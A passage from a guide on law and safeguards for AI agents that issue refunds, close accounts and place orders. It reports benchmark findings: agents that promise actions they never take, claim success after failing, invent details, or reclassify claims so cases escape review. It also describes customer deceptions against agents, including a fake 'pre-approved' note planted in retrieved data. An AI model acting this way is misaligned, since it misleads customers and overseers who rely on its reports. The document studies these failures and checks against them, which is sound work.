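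Quoine argued that the traders on the other side had been mistaken about the price, which can undo a contract if the party that benefits knew of the mistake. The program had no knowledge of its own, so the majority asked whether its programmer had written it knowing that anyone who accepted its extreme price would have to be mistaken, and meaning to profit from that. He had added that price as a fallback for when market data was missing. The majority found that he had no such knowledge, so B2C2 won. One judge, Lord Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades, and such a trader would have recognised at once that something had gone wrong.

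The majority's test suits programs that always produce the same output from the same input, but it fits a language-model agent poorly because nobody writes the price or quantity into the agent beforehand. Lord Mance's question is easier to apply to an agent, but he posed it in a dissent.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), from the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, is a template that has no force until a country enacts it. It attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. But if the user could not reasonably have expected an action, and the other party knew or should have known this, the other party can't rely on it. A supplier who receives a €20,000 order from a shop that has never spent more than €2,000 might well be unable to rely on the order. If the shop often places large orders, the supplier probably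 could.

### Decisions about individuals under the GDPR

The best-known rule requiring human involvement is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It restricts decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. According to Cutter's *Explain Yourself*, it is likely to cover decisions about recruitment, employment, and access to finance, healthcare or education.

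Even then, the company doesn't always need an employee to approve the decision first. It may decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the person affected, if a law authorises it or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can demand that a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision. The company can therefore let the agent decide and have an employee reconsider the case on request.

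After the EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, a company cannot easily argue that a person makes its decisions if an employee clicks "accept" on everything the agent recommends. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores for lenders and argued that the lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating a score was an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a vendor that scores shoppers for returns fraud may be making an automated decision if the shop closes every account with a bad score.

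Employees who take part without really deciding don't change the result. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for several drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber employees were involved, but the court found their role little more than symbolic. A reviewer therefore needs the power and information to reach a different answer, which a useful review also requires.

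The UK has loosened its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with provisions that generally allow significant decisions to be solely automated, with tighter restrictions on those that use sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. The company must still tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The main change for a company that lets an agent close accounts is that it no longer has to fit the decision into one of the EU's three exceptions.

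### Why the EU AI Act seldom applies

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires designers of high-risk systems to make effective human oversight possible. It applies to the high-risk uses the Act lists, which include recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and border control, and to safety parts of certain regulated products, although people often cite it as though it covered every business agent. Granting refunds, reordering stock and screening confidentiality agreements are not on the list. An agent that also decides whether a shopper may pay in instalments could be high-risk, because that decision may involve assessing the shopper's creditworthiness.

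Where Article 14 does apply, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The article does not generally require them to approve each decision. The Act requires confirmation by two people only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces.

### Laws that let customers reach a person

Newer consumer laws are more likely to affect refunds. California's AB 578, in force since 1 January 2026, requires food delivery platforms to refund certain failed orders to the original payment method instead of offering app credit (Morehouse, 2026, *Automation, Refunds, and Rights to a Human*). Platforms may still use automation for complaints, but must promptly connect the customer with a person if automation can't resolve the problem (Customer Experience Dive).

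A broader California law, AB 1609, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The law allows chatbots, although the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), a staff analysis of the bill, says they have become more common "and everybody hates them". The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. During business hours, they must give customers a simple way to ask for a person. They must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or offer a specific appointment within one business day.

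The 15-minute limit does not cover requests by email, web form or voicemail. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. A business meets the good-faith standard if it uses commercially reasonable practices designed to comply, so a single 20-minute wait does not automatically put it in breach.

Spain's Ley 10/2025 is stricter. It covers basic services such as energy, transport, post and telecoms, with special rules for some sectors. It also covers other companies selling to consumers in Spain if they have at least 250 employees, more than €50 million in turnover or more than €43 million on their balance sheet. Under the text in the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2025), Spain's official gazette, a customer talking to a chatbot can ask for a person at any time. Companies must answer 95 percent of these requests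 in under three minutes on average. A dissatisfied customer can then ask for a supervisor, and the company must prove that it complied.

The law came into force on 28 December 2025. According to KPMG (2026), companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt, but the law's preamble mentions a six-month transition. A company that has not yet adapted should ask a Spanish lawyer which period applies.

EU consumer law gave consumers no general right to deal with a person as of June 2025, according to LexisNexis' *EU consumer law and AI chatbots* (2025). Financial services have since become an exception under *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023), which has applied since 19 June 2026 to financial contracts that consumers make at a distance, for example online. A European Parliament summary describes a right to request human intervention where the trader uses chatbots or automated advice. This right applies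 before the contract and, where justified, after it, according to Lexgo's *Financial services contracts concluded at a distance*.

### A refund, an account and an order

The table shows how these rules apply to three decisions by an agent: refusing a consumer's €50 refund, closing a consumer's account and placing a €20,000 order with a supplier. For the American and British rules, the sums stand for similar amounts in local currency.

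| Rule | Refused €50 refund | Closed account | €20,000 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not, since the effect is too small | Yes, if losing the account has serious consequences | No, if the supplier is a company |
| UK Act of 2025 | Probably not, for the same reason | A person on request, if the consequences are serious | No, if the supplier is a company |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No | Only if the agent does a listed job, such as credit scoring | No |
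| California AB 578 | A person if automation fails, for food delivery only | Only if it comes up in a complaint about food delivery | No |
| California AB 1609 | A person on request, at large businesses | A person on request, at large businesses | No, since business-to-business lines are exempt |
| Spain's Ley 10/2025 | A person on request | A person on request | No, since it protects consumers |
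| Directive 2023/2673 | Only for a financial service | Possibly, for a financial account opened at a distance | No |
| UETA, section 14 | Requires no person | Requires no person | Binding even if nobody saw it |

Account closure is the hardest case because the harm depends on the account. Losing a bank account or the account through which someone earns a living does far more harm than losing a loyalty account with no balance. An agent that closes accounts should at least check for a balance, an open claim or a business that depends on the account, and send those cases to a person.

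When an agent refuses a refund, the access laws entitle the customer to speak to a person but don't clearly require that person to have the power to pay. A company could comply with AB 1609 by employing people who only read out the agent's refusal, but it would get little for their wages. If those employees can overturn refusals, they also give the company a check on wrong refusals, which never reach a queue of proposed payments.

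None of these rules requires a person to be involved in the order, although it involves by far the most money. Whether someone should approve it depends on the break-even calculation and on how hard it would be to cancel. The same is largely true of a confidentiality agreement between companies, except that lawyers who rely on an agent have professional duties.

### What Singapore advises

Official guidance recommends more human involvement than these laws require. In January 2026, Singapore's government published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. It advises companies to limit an agent's autonomy and access to tools and data before using it, and to define the points at which a person must approve an action. It also recommends testing agents and training the people who use them.

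The framework lets each company decide which sums count as high-stakes. A €50 refund would hardly qualify, but a €20,000 order from a new supplier probably would. Such guidance can still matter in court, because a judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care may ask what a careful company would have done. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, has given its members similar advice. PYMNTS reports that in its 2026 oversight report, FINRA warns firms to prepare for agents that act beyond what the user intended.

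### When the agent pays too much

If an agent that is allowed to pay suppliers up to €5,000 sends one of them €20,000, the company can try to recover the money from the supplier, its own bank or the vendor that sold it the agent.

A company that pays a supplier by mistake can generally reclaim the money if it owed nothing. But if its agent also placed a valid order for €20,000 of goods, the company owed the money and the supplier can keep it. A company can often recover a wrongly approved refund in theory, but few will sue a customer over €50.

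The bank will rarely bear the loss. An article on agent payments published by Mondaq sets out the American rules. If a bank follows a security procedure agreed with a business customer, and does so in good faith, the customer generally has to accept a payment even if nobody authorised it. The law also presumes that consumers who let a shopping agent use their bank details authorised its transfers, even if the agent went beyond what they wanted. A €5,000 limit therefore protects the company much better if the bank also enforces it.

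A consumer who paid by credit card can also dispute a purchase that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. In practice, the merchant loses the money if the dispute succeeds. If the agent refuses a €50 refund, the customer can therefore try again through the card issuer. A merchant with too many such disputes risks penalties or losing its ability to take card payments.

The claim against the vendor is the least certain. According to Mondaq's article, US payment law does not settle disputes between users and the platforms whose agents make payments for them. The outcome depends on what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. In the article's example, an agent follows every instruction but books a flight no sensible person would have chosen, with a one-hour connection in which the passenger has to clear customs and recheck bags.

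Software vendors commonly cap their liability by contract, which may make these questions moot. Insurance may not cover the remaining loss. PYMNTS describes policies from the startup Armilla, sold through Lloyd's of London, that cover court claims by customers and others harmed by a faulty AI product. A company that overpays a supplier faces no such claim, so it should check whether its policy also covers its own losses.

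Mondaq's article recommends writing down the kinds of payment an agent may make, the maximum amounts, and how much discretion it has when the instructions don't cover a situation. It also recommends recording what the user authorised and pausing for confirmation when the amount or recipient is unusual. For the €20,000 payment, the company would have a much stronger claim against the vendor if it had a written €5,000 limit and a log showing that the agent had received that limit than if it had only its recollection of what it had asked for.

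## Refunds that the written policy settles

Some refunds need no judgment because the company's own records answer every question the policy asks. Suppose a shop gives full refunds on unopened goods returned within 30 days and deducts 10 percent if the customer has opened the box. A customer sends back a $60 toaster on day 12, and the warehouse logs the box as unopened. The shop owes $60. (The shop and its prices are an illustration, here and below.)

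A clear policy doesn't settle a case if the facts are missing. "We refund items that arrive damaged" is as clear as the toaster rule, but no database records whether a lamp was cracked when it reached the customer. An agent can decide the toaster refund without human review much more safely than the lamp refund, even if the lamp is cheaper.

### The steps of a sound refund

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a support desk with a written procedure. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for that item and confirm eligibility before issuing a refund. If the customer is eligible, it must refund exactly the authorised amount; otherwise, it must escalate. It must tell the customer only what the records support.

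Ordinary code can enforce much of this, which leaves the agent to deal with whatever the customer actually wrote:

| Step | What code should enforce | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the customer | Match a login or one-time code to the account | Explain what is missing |
| Find the order | Show only orders on that account | Work out which order "the toaster for my sister" means |
| Read the policy | Fetch the rule for that product and purchase date | Match the customer's reason to a category in the policy |
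| Confirm eligibility | Compare dates, item status and earlier refunds | Ask for missing facts |
| Refund | Calculate the amount and pay it once, to the original card | Request the payment |
| Report | Insert the amount and date from the payment record | Write the rest of the message |

In Mohammadi's simulation, the refund tool pays even if nobody has checked eligibility, as a real payment system would. A company can prevent this by having the eligibility check issue an approval number tied to one order and one amount. The payment system then rejects any refund without a valid number. The same number prevents double payment when the payment system responds slowly and the agent tries again.

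The agent still influences the amount because it chooses the category. If the toaster's box is open, a customer who changed their mind gets $54, while one whose toaster doesn't heat may get $60. Choosing the wrong category can therefore give the customer the wrong refund, even if the code's arithmetic is correct.

Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IVR*, tested how much it helps to have code control the order of an agent's steps. They ran 703 simulated conversations about online shopping, loans and telecoms. One version of the agent received the whole procedure in one long prompt. The other received one step at a time from code that chose the next step based on the result. A conversation scored zero if the agent skipped, added or misordered any action. Otherwise, its score was the share of details the agent had entered correctly.

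With GPT-4o, the average score rose from 0.564 for the long-prompt version to 0.717 for the code-controlled one. The two scored about the same, 0.871 and 0.873, when every tool worked and the customer supplied everything. When a tool failed, the long-prompt version scored 0.511 and the code-controlled version 0.857. The long-prompt agent often carried on after a failure, whereas the code-controlled one stopped. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may need less help, but a refund agent that carries on after a failed eligibility check is dangerous enough to justify the extra code.

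Balaji and colleagues work at Observe.AI, which sells such systems. They report that the code-controlled design handles more than 6,000 calls a day in clients' contact centres. This shows that the design can run at scale, but the figure doesn't separate refunds from other calls or include the number of wrong payments, so a shop can't use it to set a limit.

Developers are still working out those limits. In a Shopify forum post, *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200*, a developer proposes capping each refund at $200 or the order value, pausing the agent after a run of errors and keeping a receipt for every action. These controls are sensible, but only the eligibility check would stop a $60 refund to a customer who returned the toaster on day 45.

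### How τ-bench tests a service agent

The best-known test of whether agents follow such procedures is τ-bench (tau-bench). Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released it in June 2024. The agent gets a policy and a set of tools for a fictional shop or airline. A second language model plays a customer, following instructions that the agent can't see, such as to return one item from an order and exchange another.

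According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent passes if the database ends up exactly as the answer key requires and the agent's replies contain the information the customer asked for. A program checks both, so no one has to judge whether the agent was helpful. The second version, τ²-bench, came out in June 2025 and added telecom support, where the customer also has to take steps such as changing a phone setting. The third, from March 2026, added voice calls and a bank whose rules the agent has to find in a large collection of documents.

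The results often include a figure called pass^k, the share of tasks that the agent solves in all k attempts. If an agent has a 90 percent chance of solving each task and the attempts are independent, its expected pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent. An agent that always solves the same nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth has the same average per attempt, but its pass^8 is 90 percent.

A company can limit human review to certain kinds of request only if the agent's failures are concentrated in them rather than scattered at random. Because a shop decides most refunds only once, it should estimate its losses from the single-attempt rate. It can use pass^k to judge whether customers with identical cases would get identical answers.

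### Current scores

In *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 59.6 percent of the 114 retail tasks in all four attempts. The follow-up, *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), reports a single-attempt rate of 80 percent. If every task had been equally hard, an agent with that rate would have solved only about 41 percent of them four times in a row. Its failures were therefore partly concentrated in particular tasks, which makes them easier to manage than failures spread evenly across all tasks.

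Scores on the banking tasks are lower. Qwen3.8 Max leads Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent ranking, with 51.3 percent, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. The test is hard because the agent starts without any business rules and has to search roughly 700 documents for both the rules and the tools, according to *Learning on the Job* (July 2026). That paper put published results for leading models at around 25 percent, so scores have risen quickly.

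It also notes that the best models had reached only about 40 percent when the benchmark's designers put the relevant documents in the prompt. Finding the rule was therefore only part of the difficulty. Having code fetch the right rule for each product makes the agent's job easier, but a shop can't assume the agent will then apply the rule correctly.

Errors in the benchmark cause some failures. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, reports that invalid tasks remain despite revisions and that the way τ-bench combines scores makes some models look better than they are. *Lost in Simulation* argues that simulated customers are unreliable substitutes for real ones. A shop can use these scores to rule out weak models, but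 not to estimate how often an agent will get the shop's refunds wrong.

### The right refund by the wrong route

An agent can pay the correct amount without checking that the customer was owed it. If it pays $60 for the unopened toaster without looking at the warehouse log, nobody loses money, but it will also pay $60 for the next toaster, even if that box has been opened.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call this "corrupt success" in *Beyond Task Completion* and measure how often it happens on τ-bench. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each retail and airline task, then had GPT-5 examine the full record of every run. They counted a success only if the agent followed the policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately, did what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question.

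Between 27 and 78 percent of the successes failed at least one of these tests, depending on the model and the domain. When those failures are no longer counted as successes, GPT-5's retail success rate falls from 79 to 58 percent, and the share of tasks it solved in all four attempts falls from 58 to 24 percent. Mistral-Large-3 had a higher ordinary score than Kimi-K2-Thinking, but its single-attempt rate falls from 68 to 16 percent, below Kimi-K2-Thinking's, so a company choosing between the two on ordinary success rates alone would have picked the one that broke more rules.

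The strict test counts a badly worded sentence about the policy the same as a forbidden payment, so these figures overstate the financial risk. GPT-5's actions complied with the policy in 91 percent of retail runs, while its statements about the policy were accurate in only 83 percent. GPT-5 also judged its own work. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 flagged airline successes by hand and confirmed about 94 percent, but this check could not reveal violations the judge had missed.

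GPT-5 repeatedly told customers it would do something, got their confirmation and then never did it, while Mistral-Large-3 made arithmetic errors in refunds and invented flight details. Calculating refunds in code would prevent the arithmetic errors, and generating confirmations from the payment record would keep an agent from announcing a refund it never made.

An agent's false claims of success are hard to catch by reading the conversation. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that claimed success after failing, and found that confident wording misled the language models grading them. The shop will probably hear about a missing refund from the customer eventually, but no one will tell it that the agent skipped an eligibility check.

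Mohammadi's experiment shows that a checker has to see more than the customer's request and the agent's reply to notice some faults in a refund. Mohammadi took correct refund runs and inserted a single fault into each, such as a skipped eligibility check or a wrong amount. Four of the six types of fault left the reply unchanged. A small language model that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34 to 76 percent of those faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often.

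When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it caught all the faults of those four types and raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs. With so few correct runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6 percent. At that rate, nearly half of the alarms would be false in a shop where 5 percent of refunds had faults. But the model missed most of the promises that Mohammadi had inserted into replies. Such a sentence from Air Canada's chatbot got the airline into trouble, so a shop needs a separate check on what its agent tells customers.

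### PolicyGuard

PolicyGuard, the system Kang and colleagues built, checks any action that would change something, such as cancelling a booking or sending a payment, before the agent can carry it out. A second language model reads the whole conversation, the policy and a checklist for that kind of action. It marks each requirement as met or not met, giving facts from the company's systems priority over the customer's claims. It then either allows the action or blocks it and tells the agent what is missing, such as the customer's confirmation. PolicyGuard does not check actions that only look something up.

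The share of τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks solved in all four attempts rose from 46 to 58 percent for GPT-5.4, from 72 to 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 48 to 60 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With only 50 tasks, some of the individual gains could be due to chance, but the improvement across the three models together is real.

GPT-5.4's entire gain from PolicyGuard came from requests it should have refused. It handled 18 of those 24 tasks correctly every time without PolicyGuard and all 24 with it. Of the 26 tasks in which the customer was entitled to a change, it completed only five reliably, with or without PolicyGuard. A second model can therefore prevent a shop's wrong approvals and still leave customers waiting for money they are owed.

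In retail, the gain was only from 68 to 69 of 114 tasks. Only seven of the retail tasks call for a refusal, so they barely test what PolicyGuard does best, and they provide very little evidence of how often an agent would pay a shop customer who isn't eligible.

Kang and colleagues also compared PolicyGuard with ToolGuard, which uses ordinary code to check the details of each proposed action without access to the conversation. ToolGuard helped GPT-5.4 but cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 72 to 58 percent because it blocked legitimate changes. Many airline rules depend on what people said, such as whether the customer agreed to the final price. When the researchers tested a version of PolicyGuard without access to the conversation, all 104 attempts to make legitimate changes failed.

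Code can still check a condition about the conversation if the shop turns it into a recorded fact. For example, the shop can show a button labelled "Accept $54 refund", and code can check for the click. The second model then only has to judge the conditions that depend on wording.

Having a separate model review the agent's proposed action worked better than having the agent review it. With the same policy and checklist, self-review raised GPT-5.4's score by 4 points, while PolicyGuard, which uses a separate model, raised it by 12. A cheaper checking model raised it by 6 points.

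Even with PolicyGuard, agents sometimes don't follow the procedure. On the airline tasks that called for a change, GPT-5.4 skipped a required lookup before 29.1 percent of its changes with PolicyGuard and 33.8 percent without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved much more, from 14.7 percent without PolicyGuard to 4.2 percent with it. PolicyGuard also doesn't check promises, so an agent can still tell a customer that a refund is coming without ever requesting one.

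The follow-up system, PolicyGuide, tracks the agent's place in the procedure throughout the conversation. It raised GPT-5.4's score from 19 to 61 percent on telecom tasks, but only from 60 to 61 percent on retail tasks. Over half of the telecom rules require steps in a fixed order, compared with 3.6 percent of the retail rules. A shop with a simple returns policy would probably benefit more from tying payment to an eligibility check than from either system.

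### False claims and edited photographs

The benchmark customers mostly ask for what their instructions specify, and few of them lie skilfully. Kang and colleagues did test three simple deceptions on the 24 airline requests that the agent should refuse. With PolicyGuard, the agent handled all 24 correctly every time when there was no deception. That fell to 21 when the customer falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved the request, 23 when the customer falsely claimed to have already passed the identity check, and 22 when the data the agent looked up contained a fake "pre-approved" note. Without PolicyGuard, the agent managed 16 to 18.

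A shop can make lies about approval or identity useless by never relying on the conversation to establish either. If a supervisor approved an exception, there should be an approval number in the system. If there isn't one, the agent can offer to ask a supervisor.

Lies are harder to deal with when the shop has no record of the facts. A customer with an intact lamp can ask an image generator to add a crack to a photograph of it. A human reviewer helps only if they can find out more than the photograph shows. The shop can ask for the lamp back, check whether the carrier reported damage or compare the picture with those from earlier claims. It could also estimate how many claims are false by requesting the return of a random sample of items reported as damaged.

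Returns cost money and annoy honest customers, so a shop may reasonably refund a $15 mug on the basis of a photograph alone. It should then treat the refund as a risk it has chosen to take, with a limit per customer, rather than as a case settled by its policy.

### Repeated claims and totals

People can get around a limit on each refund by making several smaller claims. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. If it makes three $90 purchases in a day, each is within the first limit, but the total of $270 exceeds the second. A check that looks at one purchase at a time can't detect this, however accurate it is. A customer who claims $90 for a different missing parcel every week exploits the same gap. The shop has to add up refunds by customer, and also by card and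 delivery address, since one person can open several accounts.

A total can also change after the check. In another of their examples, an insurer refers applicants with more than $250,000 in past losses to a manager. The system checks an applicant whose losses total $210,000, a later document adds $75,000, and nobody checks again. A refund agent could make the same mistake by checking a $190 coat against a $200 limit and then adding $15 for shipping. The payment system should therefore apply the limit to the final sum, immediately before it pays.

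Kurady and colleagues also describe how a series of reasonable decisions can prevent a case from reaching a reviewer. Suppose the shop has a person review every customer who makes three missing-parcel claims in a year. The agent reclassifies one claim as a late delivery and merges two others that look like duplicates, so the count drops below three. Each decision may have been right, but the agent has in effect decided who gets reviewed. Code should count the original claims and let the reviewer decide which ones to discount.

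A customer can also get around a sound policy by repeating the same claim. If an agent correctly refuses an ineligible request 90 percent of the time and the attempts are independent, a customer who tries eight times has about a 57 percent chance of succeeding at least once. In Kang and colleagues' airline tests of requests that should have been refused, GPT-5.4 without PolicyGuard handled 86.5 percent of single attempts correctly, but it handled only 75 percent of the requests correctly in all four attempts. The shop can prevent this by storing the first decision with the order and reopening it only for new evidence or an appeal to a person.

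### When the customer also has an agent

Repeating a refund request used to take the customer an evening, but software can now do it. CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* describes an executive coach in San Francisco whose agent, Fo, handles her returns. She used to skip many returns because they were too much trouble, and she says Fo got her $250 back. Meta promotes its Muse agent as a way to find money that companies and states owe the user.

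Amazon, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase have banned such agents from carrying out transactions for customers. The Stanford economist Neale Mahoney told CBS News that companies have an incentive to block them because the agents make it harder to increase revenue. Blocking may not work for long, since Wajo, the company behind the agent Fo, has human assistants who can take over when a site blocks it.

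More returns are not in themselves a sign of fraud, since many of the new claims will come from customers who were always entitled to the money. The shop does need proof that the customer authorised the agent, and it should send refunds only to the original card, so that an impostor gains nothing. It also has to revise any cap on total refunds that was based on years when customers gave up on claiming. If the cap stops payments during a surge, people should review the waiting claims. Refusing them automatically would deny honest customers their money because of the shop's bad forecast.

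### Which refunds can go through without approval

An agent can grant a refund without human review if the company's records establish every condition in the policy and code controls the amount and the recipient. Typical examples are an order cancelled before dispatch, a duplicate charge, a parcel the carrier confirms it lost and an unopened return the warehouse has logged. The refund should also be below the break-even amount for that type of case, but this amount will usually be high because these checks leave few errors.

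GPT-5.4's 80 percent success rate in simulated retail doesn't rule out letting an agent grant these refunds without human review. The simulated tasks include exchanges and changes to orders, and some failures may mean the agent did too little. If payment depends on an eligibility check, the check will block many mistaken refunds. The shop should also run the check on requests the agent turns down, and alert a person if the records show that the customer qualified.

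Some signals should stop a single refund and send it to a person:

- a record is missing, or two records disagree, for example about whether the box was open
- the customer asks for the money on a different card or account
- somebody has already claimed for the same item
- the customer mentions an approval that the system doesn't contain
- the final sum, or the customer's total for the period, is over the limit.

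Other signals should pause the agent altogether. One payment that differs from the authorised amount is enough to do this, because it means the code meant to prevent such payments has failed. The agent should also stop if the eligibility check stops working, if the hourly total passes its cap, or if the share of blocked payments rises sharply after someone changes the model, the prompt or the policy. The person who restarts it should first find the cause and review the refunds it paid since the change, because the same mistake may have passed every check on individual cases.

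## Refunds that the policy leaves open, and refusals

A shop can have every fact about a return and still not know what refund its policy requires. A warehouse log is enough to decide the refund for an unopened toaster, but it can't establish whether headphones that a customer tried for two hours count as "unused".

### One pair of headphones, several defensible refunds

Amazon takes back most items within 30 days of delivery if they are in "original or unused condition". Its policy also allows a damage fee of up to 50 percent of the price for items with "obvious signs of use". Suppose the headphones cost $100. (The prices, volumes and error rates in this and later examples are illustrations.) An agent could make any of three decisions that a careful employee could defend. It could refuse the return because two hours of listening is use, refund the full $100 because the customer only tested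 the headphones and left no marks, or deduct a fee of up to $50 because a fee for signs of use would have little point if every used item were ineligible.

The break-even formula doesn't help here because nobody has agreed on what counts as an error. One reviewer may change a $50 refund to $100 and the next may change it back, so two customers with the same headphones can get different amounts.

### How often agents agree

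*DRIP-R* measures how large this problem is. Its researchers, some of them at Amazon, built 40 return tasks around unclear clauses in Amazon's policy and combined each task with 10 customer personas, giving 400 scenarios. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B each played the agent, while GPT-4o mini played the customer. A conversation could end in a full or partial refund, a gift card, a replacement, a refusal, a handover to a person or the customer giving up.

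All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2 percent of scenarios. In 13.3 percent, each reached a different one.

The researchers also ran each model three times on 98 of the scenarios. Two runs gave the same outcome 69.5 percent of the time for GPT-4.1, 46.7 percent for Qwen, 34.2 percent for GPT-5 and 28.6 percent for gpt-oss-120b. At GPT-5's rate, two customers with the same request would get different outcomes about two times in three. GPT-5 scored best on most measures of how well it conducted the conversation, so a shop can't assume a more capable model will be more consistent.

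The 4.2 percent figure overstates how much the models differ, because four models are much less likely to all agree than two runs are. On the same 98 scenarios, pairs of models from different developers agreed 26.7 percent of the time on average, not far below GPT-5's agreement with itself.

An ordinary returns queue would probably produce less disagreement. The researchers chose 35 of the 40 tasks because trial runs of them had ended in different ways. The simulated customer also worded its messages differently each time, and the agents ran with some deliberate randomness, so unclear policy doesn't explain all the variation. Forty tasks based on one company's policy are a small sample, and newer models than these may behave differently.

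A smaller airline version used a policy based on Ryanair's. In that version, GPT-4.1 changed its outcome between runs in 16 of 100 scenarios, and GPT-5 did so in 46. GPT-5's count fell to 23 after the researchers merged outcomes that meant nearly the same thing.

People disagreed about the retail tasks too. The three annotators found an average of 4.1 plausible outcomes for each of the 10 tasks they examined, and their selections matched exactly only 10 percent of the time. The annotators could select more than one outcome, so these figures don't measure how often three clerks would pay different amounts. But they suggest that sending every such case to whichever clerk is free won't make the refunds consistent.

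### The customer's personality and the agent's manner

In *DRIP-R*, the balance between the customer's goals and the company's interest also shifted slightly towards the customer if the persona was extraverted or prone to worry, and slightly towards the company if the persona was agreeable. The correlations were between 0.05 and 0.11 in size, too weak to notice in a single case, and they come from 10 personas. Agents refused male and female personas about equally often.

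*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a larger simulation, with 2,500 scenarios built from complaints that customers had sent to companies on X. Agents often gave in too readily to aggressive customers and failed to take the initiative with passive ones. A shop could check its own records for this pattern by comparing what polite and angry customers received for the same problem.

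The agent's assigned manner had a clearer effect. *DRIP-R* used five, from "direct" to "very helpful". With every model, direct agents refused most often and very helpful ones least often. The researchers had partly asked for this, since their descriptions allowed the very helpful agent to bend small rules and required the direct one to apply the policy strictly. But a shop can make the same change by accident when someone rewrites the agent's instructions to make it sound warmer. The new version may pay out more, so the shop should rerun some past cases before releasing it.

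### Do past decisions make an agent consistent?

Claims departments often look up similar cases so that they treat customers alike. A shop can do this for an agent by having software find similar past decisions and place them next to the policy. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, tested how such cases affect the agent's decision.

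The researchers paraphrased nine public policies, including those of Steam, Airbnb and Best Buy, and wrote requests under them. They kept 65 close calls, which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved on some tries and denied on others. They then gave the model each request with three past cases that were near-copies of it. When they changed only the recorded decisions on those cases from "deny" to "approve", the approval rate for the new requests rose by 42 percentage points. The rise was 33 points with GPT-5.6 Luna and 31 points with Claude Haiku 5.5, which they tested only on invented policies.

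In one example, a customer wants a refund for a game bought nine days earlier because an update removed the cooperative mode that the shop advertised. The customer has played for three hours, and the policy guarantees refunds only for less than two hours of play. DeepSeek approved the request in none of six tries when the past cases were marked as denied, and in all six when the same cases were marked as approved.

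Past decisions can make an agent more consistent, but they can also make it repeat a mistake. DeepSeek approved 55 percent of the close calls when it saw no past cases. Its approval rate was highest, at 74 percent, when it saw past cases that were recorded as approved but should have been denied under the rules.

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect from the decisions. When the researchers removed the recorded decisions, DeepSeek approved requests 26 percentage points less often when shown past cases that deserved approval than when shown ones that deserved denial. A request with three hours of play may look weaker beside three requests with less than two hours. The effect was about as large on requests that human annotators would have approved as on those they would have denied, so it wasn't just correcting the model's mistakes.

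Even correctly decided past cases can make an agent stricter. DeepSeek approved 44 percent of requests when shown three rightly approved cases and 29 percent when shown three rightly denied ones, compared with 55 percent when shown no past cases.

The size of these effects depends on the request and on which past cases the agent sees. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, changing their recorded decisions moved approval by only 9 points. The effect was also small for requests outside the selected close calls. But a search for similar cases is designed to find near-copies of the current request, and shops most want guidance on close calls.

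Yao and colleagues also tried having a model decide each stored case again, from its facts alone, before the agent saw it. Without this step, the agent's decisions shifted by about 18 points towards the false records when a quarter of the stored decisions were reversed at random, and by 40 points when the reversed cases were the ones the search ranked highest. Deciding the stored cases again cut the shift to 10 points or less. But the checking model introduced its own errors, and the method missed its goal on the measure the researchers had chosen beforehand.

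A simpler precaution is to let the agent use a past decision as precedent only if a person has confirmed it. Otherwise, the agent's first answer to a close call, which may have been little better than a guess, becomes a reason to decide later cases the same way. When the shop changes a rule, it should also remove the cases decided under the old one.

### Settling the rule once

If 50 customers a month return headphones they have tried, a person can decide each time whether the headphones count as unused, or the shop can add a definition to its policy: "An item is unused if the customer has only tested it and it shows no marks or wear." The warehouse can then check for marks and wear, and the agent can apply the definition.

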